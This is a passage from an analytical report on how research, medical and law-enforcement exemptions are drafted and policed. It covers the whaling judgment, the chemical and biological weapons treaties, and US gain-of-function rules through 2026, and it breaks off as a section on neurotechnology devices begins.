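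The whaling went ahead, and Japan took 333 minke whales in 2018–19, during the fourth and last NEWREP-A survey. *Epibiotic fauna of the Antarctic minke whale as a reliable indicator* used them to study small organisms that live on whales. In 2019 Japan left the whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling, so it no longer needed the research exemption. In *Japan’s Resumption of Commercial Whaling and Its Duty to Cooperate*, Wold discusses Japan's duty to cooperate with the commission under the law of the sea and general international law.

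### How far a reasonableness test can reach

A research program can fail the Court's test because its means do not match its aims, even without proof that anyone lied. Sincere researchers can also fail it if they use more of a restricted thing than their work requires. But the test depended on a detailed plan that Japan had already put on record, whose numbers the judges could compare with each other and with the later catches. Regulators would need similar records to apply the test to an AI research exemption.

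The test is much weaker against a well-designed pretext. After the judgment, any government could write its next plan to match what the judges had looked for. Japan's next plan, NEWREP-A, may have been better science or a better disguise, and a court that doesn't consider motives cannot tell which if the plan is coherent. Still, to make its case, Japan cut its minke target by about 60% and dropped the other two species. The cut was smaller in practice, since the new target of 333 whales a year was still more than three times the catch in 2012–13.

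The ruling also came late, more than eight years after the first JARPA II permits, and the Court never considered whether the original JARPA was legal. The delay did limited damage to whale populations, and Australia did not argue that the planned catches would harm the stocks. But a dangerous virus released by accident could spread around the world long before a court held its first hearing, so someone has to apply the test to that kind of research before it begins.

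## Does loose wording cause the trouble? Chemical and biological weapons

The judges in the whaling case could test Japan's claim because Japan had put its targets and calculations on record. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar test of purpose and quantity to every toxic chemical, but the amount of evidence governments must supply varies with the chemical and its use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on nearly the same test but has no inspectors. Comparing the two treaties helps show whether exemptions are abused because their wording is vague or because nobody checks how people use them.

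### The general purpose criterion

Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention (text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW) sets out the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals must be intended for a purpose the treaty permits, and their types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. Article II(9) lists research and medicine alongside industry and farming as permitted purposes.

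The first condition concerns intent, and the second concerns facts that an outsider could in principle observe. A hospital that keeps a few grams of a strong anaesthetic in a locked cupboard meets both. An army medical depot that holds several tonnes of the same drug fails the second, even if its commander sincerely calls it a medical reserve, because the quantity does not fit that purpose.

The convention defines toxic chemicals by their effects, so the criterion also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. For this reason, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and Julian Perry Robinson, of the University of Sussex, called it the heart of the treaty in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994). The two edited a quarterly bulletin on chemical weapons.

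"Types and quantities" is a loose phrase, but people have drawn fairly definite conclusions from it. Wheelis wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that in a lawful American programme on incapacitating agents for the police, civilian agencies would fund the work, it would be unclassified, and the munitions would be of a kind that police commonly use. The research he found in 2003 failed most of these tests. The military had started and funded most of the projects, much of the work was secret, and one project was a mortar shell with a range of several miles. He did not accuse the United States of a breach, since the convention does not forbid research as such.

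The phrase has also changed a government's behaviour. In September 2010, researchers found a Turkish state-owned arms maker promoting a mortar round filled with tear gas at a South African arms fair. Its range was about eight kilometres, much farther than riot police would need. According to Crowley (2016), in *Perilous Paths*, Turkey's ambassador to the OPCW confirmed that the convention prohibited such ammunition, and Turkey reported destroying its remaining rounds. This happened without an inspector, but Turkey was willing to accept the point and the company had advertised the product.

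### Research and medicine under Schedule 1

The convention sets much tighter rules for the chemicals in its Schedule 1, which include nerve agents. According to the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, these chemicals have little or no lawful use. Governments may keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. No country may hold more than one tonne in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out further limits on production:

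| Place of production | Limit | Purposes | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | The national limit of 1 tonne | All four | Yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg a year | Protective only | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

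A government must describe a new declared facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. Every year it also reports what each facility made, used and stored, and for what purpose, along with what it expects to make the following year. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the facilities with a 10 kg limit, they also check that the quantities match the needs of the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical. Nobody made this kind of check on Japan's whaling programme before the ships sailed.

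The rules still allow exceptions for medicine. Governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. A later addition lets them give notice as late as the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, sent for medical or diagnostic purposes. This exemption specifies the substance, the amount and the use, and the notice still leaves a record.

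The laboratories in the last row of the table are the weak point. If 50 of them each made 90 grams in a year, they would produce 4.5 kg without having to tell the OPCW. That is far below the national limit, but each national government has to keep track of the total itself. The drafters excluded protective work from this allowance, so a defence laboratory cannot use it to study weapons agents without reporting them.

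Lists also go out of date. In 2019 the member governments added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). It was the first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. The general purpose criterion already covered these chemicals, but the caps and inspections that come with listing did not apply to them until then.

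### The law enforcement exemption

Police may not use Schedule 1 chemicals, because law enforcement is not among the four purposes for which the convention allows them. They may use riot control agents such as tear gas. The convention defines these agents and requires governments to declare the name and structure of each one they hold. For any other chemical intended for law enforcement, it specifies no properties, sets no numerical limit and requires no declaration. Only the general purpose criterion and the ban on chemical warfare apply. Most incapacitating chemical agents are in this less regulated category.

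In March 1994, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Meselson and Perry Robinson pointed out that it did not define law enforcement. They asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" A government could develop and stockpile almost any chemical outside Schedule 1 as long as it said the chemical was for the police, and it could keep even the chemical's name secret. They feared that growing police and military interest in immobilising drugs would lead governments to use the loophole to develop new weapons.

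They also explained how the ambiguous wording came about. A minority of governments wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond normal policing, or that critics might say went beyond it. Others wanted to allow only domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control, as an early draft by the chair of the talks had done. One government needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. Facing an August 1992 deadline, the negotiators settled on wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Better drafting alone would not have helped, because the governments disagreed about what to allow.

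*“Law Enforcement” and the CWC* (2002), an editorial in the same bulletin, pointed out that the wish to protect executions did not explain why governments need not even name their law enforcement chemicals. It attributed this omission to the shortage of time. It supported a definition of law enforcement under which a government may enforce its own laws only where international law gives it jurisdiction, and may never use the exemption for a method of warfare. It considered the constraints inadequate even with that definition, and recommended that governments declare the identity of these chemicals in advance.

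### The Moscow siege and the European Court

The editorial appeared two months after Russian forces used a fentanyl derivative against the hostage-takers in the Moscow theatre. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the siege lasted from 23 to 26 October 2002 and involved more than 900 hostages. Investigators counted 129 dead hostages by the end of the year and asked experts to examine the 125 deaths not caused by bullets.

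Survivors and relatives took Russia to the court. The government relied on its 1998 law against terrorism, which calls for minimal transparency about counter-terrorism methods, and on an international convention that obliges states to secure the release of hostages. It argued that the bombs in the theatre could have killed everyone and that the gas was meant to put the terrorists to sleep. The government's experts found no "direct causal link" between the gas and the deaths. The judges called it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously of existing illnesses.

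The court nevertheless held unanimously that the decision to storm the building and use gas did not violate the right to life. The threat to the hostages was real, and the gas left them a high chance of survival if the rescue went well. But the rescue went badly, and the medical teams, who had prepared for gunshot and blast wounds, probably learned about the gas only when the evacuation was almost over, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note no. 147* (2011). The court found violations in the planning of the rescue and in the investigation, whose team included officials from the agencies responsible for the operation. The government said all the crisis headquarters' working papers had been destroyed.

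This was a ruling on human rights, so it did not settle whether the stock was legal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia never disclosed the formula, even to its own investigators, so the European judges could not determine which rules governed the gas. Any court applying the convention would have a similar problem, because it could not judge whether a chemical's type and quantity fit a purpose without knowing both.

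Critics could object to the gas under the existing wording. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued before the 2008 review conference that the more toxic a chemical is, and the harder its dose is to control, the less suitable it is for law enforcement. It cited Russian researchers who had calculated that a gas meant to disable 95% of the people in a building would inevitably kill some of them. Wheelis had reached the opposite conclusion about the Moscow operation. According to Crowley, no governing body of the OPCW said which view was right in the 13 years after the siege.

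### Medical research that looks like weapons work

The research exemption raises a similar difficulty, but less publicly. *Down the Slippery Slope* (Crowley and Dando, 2014) surveyed nine countries for work that might help someone develop incapacitating agents, relying mostly on published documents in English.

A Czech case shows how hard it may be to identify the purpose of research from its content. Between 2005 and 2007, Czech scientists published papers on medical sedatives and anaesthetics, tested some of them on monkeys, and described the drugs as potential "pharmacological non-lethal weapons". Work on such drugs continued after 2007, but the later papers did not mention weapons, and one dealt with immobilising apes. In 2014 the Czech authority responsible for the convention said that the research had "justifiable medical goals" and that publicity had created a false impression. Many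 of the same results would be useful to a vet who needs to sedate an ape safely and a weapons designer who wants to subdue a prisoner.

In India, a defence research organisation studied fentanyl and related drugs, including in aerosol form. The government said the work was only for protection. Scientists at an Iranian university controlled by the Revolutionary Guard did comparable work, which their government described as purely scientific. Crowley and Dando did not claim to know which explanations were true. They attributed the uncertainty to the many possible uses of the research, the difficulty of establishing intent, and disagreement about what the convention allows.

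Published papers are a poor guide to secret programmes, because a government hiding weapons work would probably not let its scientists publish it. The survey makes a stronger case that there is no way to resolve such doubts. A government has to report each year on its programmes for protection against chemical weapons, although only 101 governments had ever done so by the end of 2012. It has no similar duty to report medical research on unscheduled drugs, or law enforcement research. It must prevent misuse at home, but the authority that vouches for a laboratory may belong to the same government that funds it. Crowley and Dando warned that the lack of reporting could hide a weapons programme or make harmless research look like one.

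Chemistry alone cannot settle the question either. *Incapacitating chemical agents* (2013), a report on an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), records that no technical line separates "incapacitating" from "lethal" agents. Some anaesthetics are as toxic as some agents made for war.

### The 2021 decision

At the 2008 review conference, Switzerland raised the use by police of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and Australia and the United States later joined its campaign. The member governments voted in December 2021. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records their decision that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Devices designed to release them this way would count as chemical weapons.

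The decision rests on scientific advice that drugs such as fentanyl can be safe under medical control but have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. People in a room breathe in different amounts and react differently to the same amount. The 52 sponsoring governments (OPCW, 2021) could therefore argue that they were applying the treaty's requirement on types of chemical rather than writing a new ban.

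According to Jakob, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, 85 governments voted for the decision, 10 voted against it and 33 abstained. Most opponents said the decision had no basis in the convention and amounted to an amendment made without the proper procedure. Some abstainers objected more to the process than to the content, or disliked that the OPCW was increasingly voting instead of seeking consensus. Iran and Russia formally dissociated themselves from the result. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and said some 10,000 such substances had uses in fields such as farming and medicine, TASS reported.

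Shulgin's figure is a reasonable objection to banning the substances, but the decision bans only one way of using them. The complaint about procedure is stronger. The negotiators had failed to agree on this point in 1992, and a formal amendment fails if a single government votes against it, so the sponsors had good reason to prefer a vote that needed only a two-thirds majority. *OPCW*, Quinn's (2021) summary of the conference, reports that even South Korea, which supported the decision, said it expressed a common understanding and created no obligations.

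The decision is also narrow. It does not cover darts, injections, or chemicals that act on the body in other ways, and the Red Cross warned governments not to infer that those were acceptable. It does not restrict medical or protective research. It also creates no duty to declare stocks, the remedy that the 2002 editorial and the Center had both recommended. Because the decision depends on current science, a drug with a wider safety margin could reopen the argument.

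The American *Condition 10(C) Report*, an official review of compliance with the convention, says the decision was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The decision gives other governments a clearer standard for condemning such a programme, but no new way to find one. The treaty's next review conference, in May 2023, ended without an agreed final report.

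The war in Ukraine has since tested the older and clearer rule on tear gas, which lets police use the gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a type of tear gas, in samples from a front-line trench, but did not say who had used it. Wheelis had feared that stronger drugs would be diverted in this way. Here, a stock that is lawful for police made a banned use easier, although there was little doubt about what the rule meant.

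### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids governments to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It is stricter than the chemical treaty in that it has no exemption for law enforcement. It clearly allows vaccine research and forbids growing germs for use in a bomb.

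But the treaty has no inspectors, no caps and no equivalent of the Schedule 1 declarations. In the 1980s, governments agreed to exchange some information about their laboratories each year, but many do not. Each government polices research in its own country, and some do this partly through funding rules for pathogen research. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto over any action.

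The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, but in the early 1970s it also set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Its institutes secretly developed biological weapons for the military, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Because the medical work was real, it was a better cover than a fake company would have been. A visitor would have expected to see fermenters and freeze-dryers, since vaccine plants need them too.

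In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Meselson, who studied the question for years, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. He could lead a team to the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

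Looser or tighter wording would have made little difference here. Soviet officials denied that they were making weapons, rather than arguing that the treaty allowed it, and other governments had no right to check.

Inspections might have shortened the deception, but an early attempt showed their limits. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991, British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts insisted the work was for vaccines and defence. Quantity limits are also less useful in biology, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and grow more from a tiny sample. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the treaty, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence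 secrets.

### How much the wording explains

The chemical treaty uses the words "research", "medical" and "pharmaceutical" for both ordinary toxic chemicals and Schedule 1 chemicals, and they are no more precise for Schedule 1. But someone who invokes them for a Schedule 1 chemical, such as a nerve agent, must stay below a fixed limit and, above 100 grams a year, show the work to inspectors. For the medical and research exemptions, the missing checks therefore matter more than the choice of words.

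However, the comparison overstates what the checks achieve, because so few people have a legitimate use for Schedule 1 chemicals. A limit of one tonne barely affects medicine. A similar regime for every drug that acts on the brain would burden thousands of hospitals and companies, and inspectors would struggle to find the few suspicious users among them. The Soviet case avoids this bias because vaccine research was common and useful. It shows that a purpose test fails without verification, but not that verification would have made the test work.

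Wording explains more of the trouble over law enforcement. Russia used its gas while the world's media watched, yet informed critics disagreed about whether it had broken the treaty. Inspectors would have learned the formula and the size of the stock, but they would still have needed a rule about which chemicals police may hold. A definition agreed in 1992 would have supplied that rule. It might not have stopped the operation, since the government believed hundreds of people were about to die, but it would have made the stock illegal beforehand.

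Even strict rules backed by inspectors depend on governments being willing to confront one another. In August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a novichok nerve agent. Russia denied responsibility, while Britain and the United States accused it of violating the convention. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other governments used the convention's consultation procedure, which gave Russia ten days to answer. Jakob reports that Russia replied with questions of its own and that each side called the other's answers insufficient. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

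## Who should decide that an exemption applies? Gain-of-function research

The weapons treaties leave governments to judge one another's claims. Under the American rules on gain-of-function research, the agency that funds an experiment has usually judged whether the restrictions apply to it. These rules control only federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, only one that covers a list of dangerous agents.

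### The 2014 pause and its footnote

In 2014, federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. That October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the respiratory tract. It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

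An exemption in a footnote allowed the head of the funding agency to let a project continue by determining that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The U.S. government (2014) explained the procedure in questions and answers published that November. A scientist would ask the official who managed the grant, the agency's staff would consider the request, and the head of the agency would decide in writing. The agency also decided whether the pause covered an experiment when this was unclear. Neither document required it to publish its reasons.

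The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of the health department that funds most American medical research, first identified 18 projects and asked their lead scientists to assess whether the pause applied. NIH director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the final number was 21 and that 10 of those projects later received exemptions.

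An exemption rate of nearly half could mean that the pause covered a lot of valuable work, or that "urgently necessary" was an easy test to pass. Both readings have some support. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the exempted projects concerned flu or MERS. Discover explained that researchers have no small animal in which to study the disease using the natural MERS virus, so they have to adapt the virus to one before they can test drugs. But Collins described the system that replaced the pause as "just a way of regularizing the process", which suggests that exemptions had become routine approvals.

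The pause did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. These limits were harder to interpret broadly than the footnote because they depended on what a laboratory made, not on how urgently anyone needed it.

### The 2017 framework

The pause ended in December 2017 with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The health department replaced it with a framework under which a departmental panel would review proposals to create or use "enhanced" pathogens that might cause a pandemic. One of the panel's eight criteria was that the risks be justified when compared with the benefits to society, although the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to be greater. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of this research, told Scientific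 American that the standard was "insufficient to protect the public".

The framework's definition of enhanced pathogens excluded surveillance, such as collecting samples of viruses and sequencing their genes. It also excluded vaccine development and production, including the creation of virus strains that grow quickly enough for manufacturing. Flu vaccines need updating every year, so a long review of each new strain could have delayed them.

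Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, objected to the exclusion for surveillance. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre CIDRAP, reports his argument that creating a new strain for surveillance does not make it any less risky. Sampling wild birds creates no new virus, but a laboratory might modify a bird flu virus to learn which mutations field workers should look for. It could describe this work as part of a surveillance programme, and the funding agency would have to decide whether the exclusion covered it.

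The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). It may have reviewed so few because few scientists proposed dangerous work, or because funding agencies seldom referred such work to the panel.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

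The best-known dispute about these rules concerns a 2014 NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that studies diseases that spread from animals to people. Under the grant, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered the work and that the departmental panel should later have reviewed it. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not enhance its ability to spread. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither set of rules applied.

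The campaign group U.S. Right to Know says in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an informal group of senior NIH scientists advised on such questions during the pause. It adds that some of the hybrid viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with some human genes. Critics therefore accused officials of testifying falsely that the work was not gain-of-function research under the rules.

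The 2014 rule depended on what someone could reasonably anticipate before an experiment, and a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, so the mouse results do not settle whether the NIH applied the rule correctly. They are a better argument for stopping and reassessing a project when it produces something unexpected. The origin of COVID-19, on which members of a congressional subcommittee disagreed in 2024, is a separate question. Even if the virus came from nature, the NIH decided whether a restriction applied to research it was funding. An outside panel might have reached the same conclusion, but its decision would have been easier to trust.

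### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified for that review. Zimmer and Mueller reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but criticised the government for keeping details of its reviews from the public.

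The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for replacing the policy within 120 days and suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The September 2025 deadline passed without a replacement.

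The suspension provided an unusually clear example of self-approval inside an agency. The NIH required grant holders to review their own research for dangerous work, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine. It also asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list projects that might count as dangerous. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said the staff had identified such projects but then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones were dangerous and shortened the list. The agency's deputy director ordered them to submit the full list.

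In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. Almost none involved viruses, Britschgi reported, and even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the selection. Ebright accused the officials in charge of virology grants of leaving out "even the most glaringly obvious projects". About half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article on the new rules. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous new epidemic. If Ebright is right, the NIH suspended projects that few critics worried about and let the ones that worried them most continue.

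### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. government dated its new policy 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July. The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
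- disrupting useful immune responses or the effect of vaccines
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

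Previous policies relied on lists of agents, while this one covers any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm a living thing. The seven outcomes alone would therefore cover much ordinary biology. For example, a team that adapts a virus to mice to test a drug has changed which species the virus infects. Most of the limits on the policy's scope must therefore come from the second condition, which is the vaguer of the two. The policy's examples include a surge in admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses that affect an important farm product. But it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of money, and it also counts an "information hazard", so publishing a result might be enough to meet the condition.

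Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh possible contributions to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the negative consequences. This adds part of a purpose test to a rule that appears to ban outcomes. A scientist can therefore argue that an experiment is not "dangerous" because it is useful, even though the policy opens by declaring that some research should not happen under any circumstances.

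The policy also states that it "does not prohibit development of essential medical products" or of countermeasures against biological weapons. It does not define "essential" or name anyone to decide what qualifies. On a narrow reading, the sentence is there only to reassure companies that ordinary vaccine work falls outside the ban. On a wide reading, it exempts any experiment that is part of developing a product. A company could then create a drug-resistant bacterium to test a new antibiotic and call the whole project drug development. The sentence appears in the policy's statement of purpose, not in the table of what agencies may fund, which favours the narrow reading. Agencies could remove the doubt by confirming that reading in their guidance.

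The treatment of a project depends on how someone classifies it and who pays:

| Type of research | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | No federal funding |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function | Federal funding possible after independent review |
| Purely computational | Not banned, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life science funding | The institution must report dangerous and potentially dangerous work every year |
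| Privately funded, elsewhere | The government encourages equivalent oversight |

### Who decides under the 2026 policy

A single independent body will review potentially dangerous projects for all federal agencies. Its task is to make sure that each project falls outside the definition of dangerous research, so on paper it has no power to exempt research that meets the definition. The lead scientist must submit an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the ban. According to Huxiu, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work.

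That is only partly true. The funding agencies set up the review body, and its members can include government officials. It gives the agency a recommendation, and the policy does not say what happens if the agency disagrees. Esvelt had asked for a board that would make the decision itself. Still, the body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report every year on its recommendations. An agency would find it harder to hide that it had ignored this advice than to hide a decision made by its own staff.

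The earlier decision, whether a project needs review at all, starts with the lead scientist. Before applying for federal money, the scientist must determine whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous and confirm the answer in writing. The scientist's institution must also confirm that the answer is correct (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The funding agency then checks these statements and looks for projects that scientists and institutions have missed.

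The review body "may" audit up to 25% of negative statements each year, in which a scientist says that no review is necessary. The policy sets no minimum. If a laboratory makes four false statements in separate applications and the body audits a random 25% of all statements, it has about a 68% chance of checking at least one of the four. If it audits 5%, the chance falls to about 19%.

The penalties may deter some people from lying even if audits are rare. An institution can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for new life science grants for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses.

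But the same penalties can apply to a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody expected. Gronvall objected that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. A cautious scientist therefore has reason to send even harmless projects for review, while a dishonest one might still risk the audit. The policy would work better if it severely punished late reporting and false statements but protected people who promptly reported unexpected results.

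### Emergencies and national security

An agency head can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days instead of 90, after consulting the White House science office and the national security adviser. The research's potential benefits must exceed its risks, and it must be either necessary for responding to a declared health or agricultural emergency or "critical to national security".

This is stricter than the 2014 footnote, which let the agency head exempt a project without outside review. The emergency route also depends on a public declaration, which outsiders can check. The national security route has no such condition, and the policy does not define "critical". If the work were secret, outsiders would find it hard to detect an exaggerated claim. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same problem with defensive research.

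The text is unclear about what a fast review can approve. It never says that dangerous research becomes eligible for funding, but comparing benefits with risks would be an odd condition for merely moving a project up the queue. A future administration could read the text as permission to waive the ban. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised the NIH on the policy, told Britschgi that officials had disagreed about whether to allow waivers, how much the public should see, and whether agencies could "bypass the whole process on national security grounds".

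### Computer models and private money

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that instead of restricting the computer work, the government will set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. The exclusion makes sense because computer models are one of the safer alternatives that opponents of dangerous experiments recommend. But it would also allow one team to design an agent with a federal grant and another to make it later with private money.

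The government acknowledges in a footnote that it needs new legislation to stop all dangerous research in the country. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities also have private money. Boston University said one of its disputed studies fell outside the earlier rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

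A university that receives federal life science funding would now have to report a study like that if it were potentially dangerous. The policy "strongly" encourages the university to prevent dangerous work but does not require it to. A company with no federal funding does not have to report, although it may harm its chances of getting federal money later. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the restrictions should cover private money too. For now, a laboratory with enough private money can avoid the ban without needing an exemption.

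### What the pauses cost

The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the new policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Viruses mutate constantly, and supporters of the research want to find the dangerous mutations before they appear in nature. Some supporters say the results help governments decide which wild strains need a vaccine in reserve.

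Lipsitch replied in 2017 that these modified viruses "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". He pointed out that natural strains all differ, so proving that one can evolve to spread easily is little evidence that another can. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, took a position between the two. He thought health officials needed to know whether Ebola could become airborne, but did not want the public to have a blueprint.

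Most of the evidence about how the 2014 pause hindered research comes from the scientists it affected. The government expected the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, had to put approved bird flu projects on hold. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work was in limbo and that a lot of time went into justifying research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison used methods that didn't involve live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and planned to test its findings on live virus once the pause ended. This suggests that safer methods can replace some of the work with live virus, though Kawaoka evidently did not think they could replace all of it.

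None of these accounts identifies a vaccine or drug that the pause prevented, although such a loss would be hard to detect. The pause's benefits are also hard to measure. No single database records American laboratory accidents, so the Congressional Research Service could not cite a reliable estimate of how often a modified virus might escape.

The 2025 suspension offers clearer evidence of waste. Besides the tuberculosis projects, it stopped some studies of antibodies against deadly viruses, even though those studies did not directly use a pathogen. Supporters of a ban can accept losing bird flu experiments, but they gain little from stopping research that poses hardly any pandemic risk. A better definition, or a reviewer who understood the work and had no stake in it, could have prevented much of this waste.

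### Progress by December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body. The deadline was 18 October 2026 counting from the policy's date, though Huxiu gives 26 October, 90 days after the policy's release. The deadline for agency guidance is less clear, because one part of the policy allows 120 days and another allows 180. The shorter period ended in mid-November, and the longer one runs until mid-January 2027. The NIH committed itself to 120 days in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

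In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page still listed the suspended research as paused until the NIH set its own requirements. By early December, there was no sign in the news that the review body had started work or that agencies had issued their guidance. The suspension continues until both are in place, so the projects stopped in July 2025 have probably waited more than 16 months. An urgent project could face the same delay, because the faster procedure for emergencies depends on the same review body.

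## Does a medical or research label limit use? Neurotechnology

Neurotechnology covers devices that record or change the activity of the nervous system. Governments have rarely banned any of it outright, so the evidence about exemptions comes from bans on particular medical devices, court rulings and laws on brain data. While virologists and their funders argued over which experiments were dangerous, people in neurotechnology argue more often over whether a device is medical equipment, a research tool or a consumer product, because different rules apply to each.

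California's privacy law defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", and excludes anything inferred from other information, according to Gadget Review's *California’s Neural Data Protection Law*. The definition therefore covers a headset's recording of electrical activity in the brain, but not a guess about someone's mood based on how fast they type.

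### The shock devices at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, treats children and adults with severe disabilities, including some whom other facilities could not help. Some bang their heads or bite themselves, and a few have broken bones or blinded themselves. To make them stop, the center gives some patients electric shocks to the skin with a device that it makes and calls a graduated electronic decelerator. Another person can trigger the shock, or the device can deliver one automatically when it detects certain movements.

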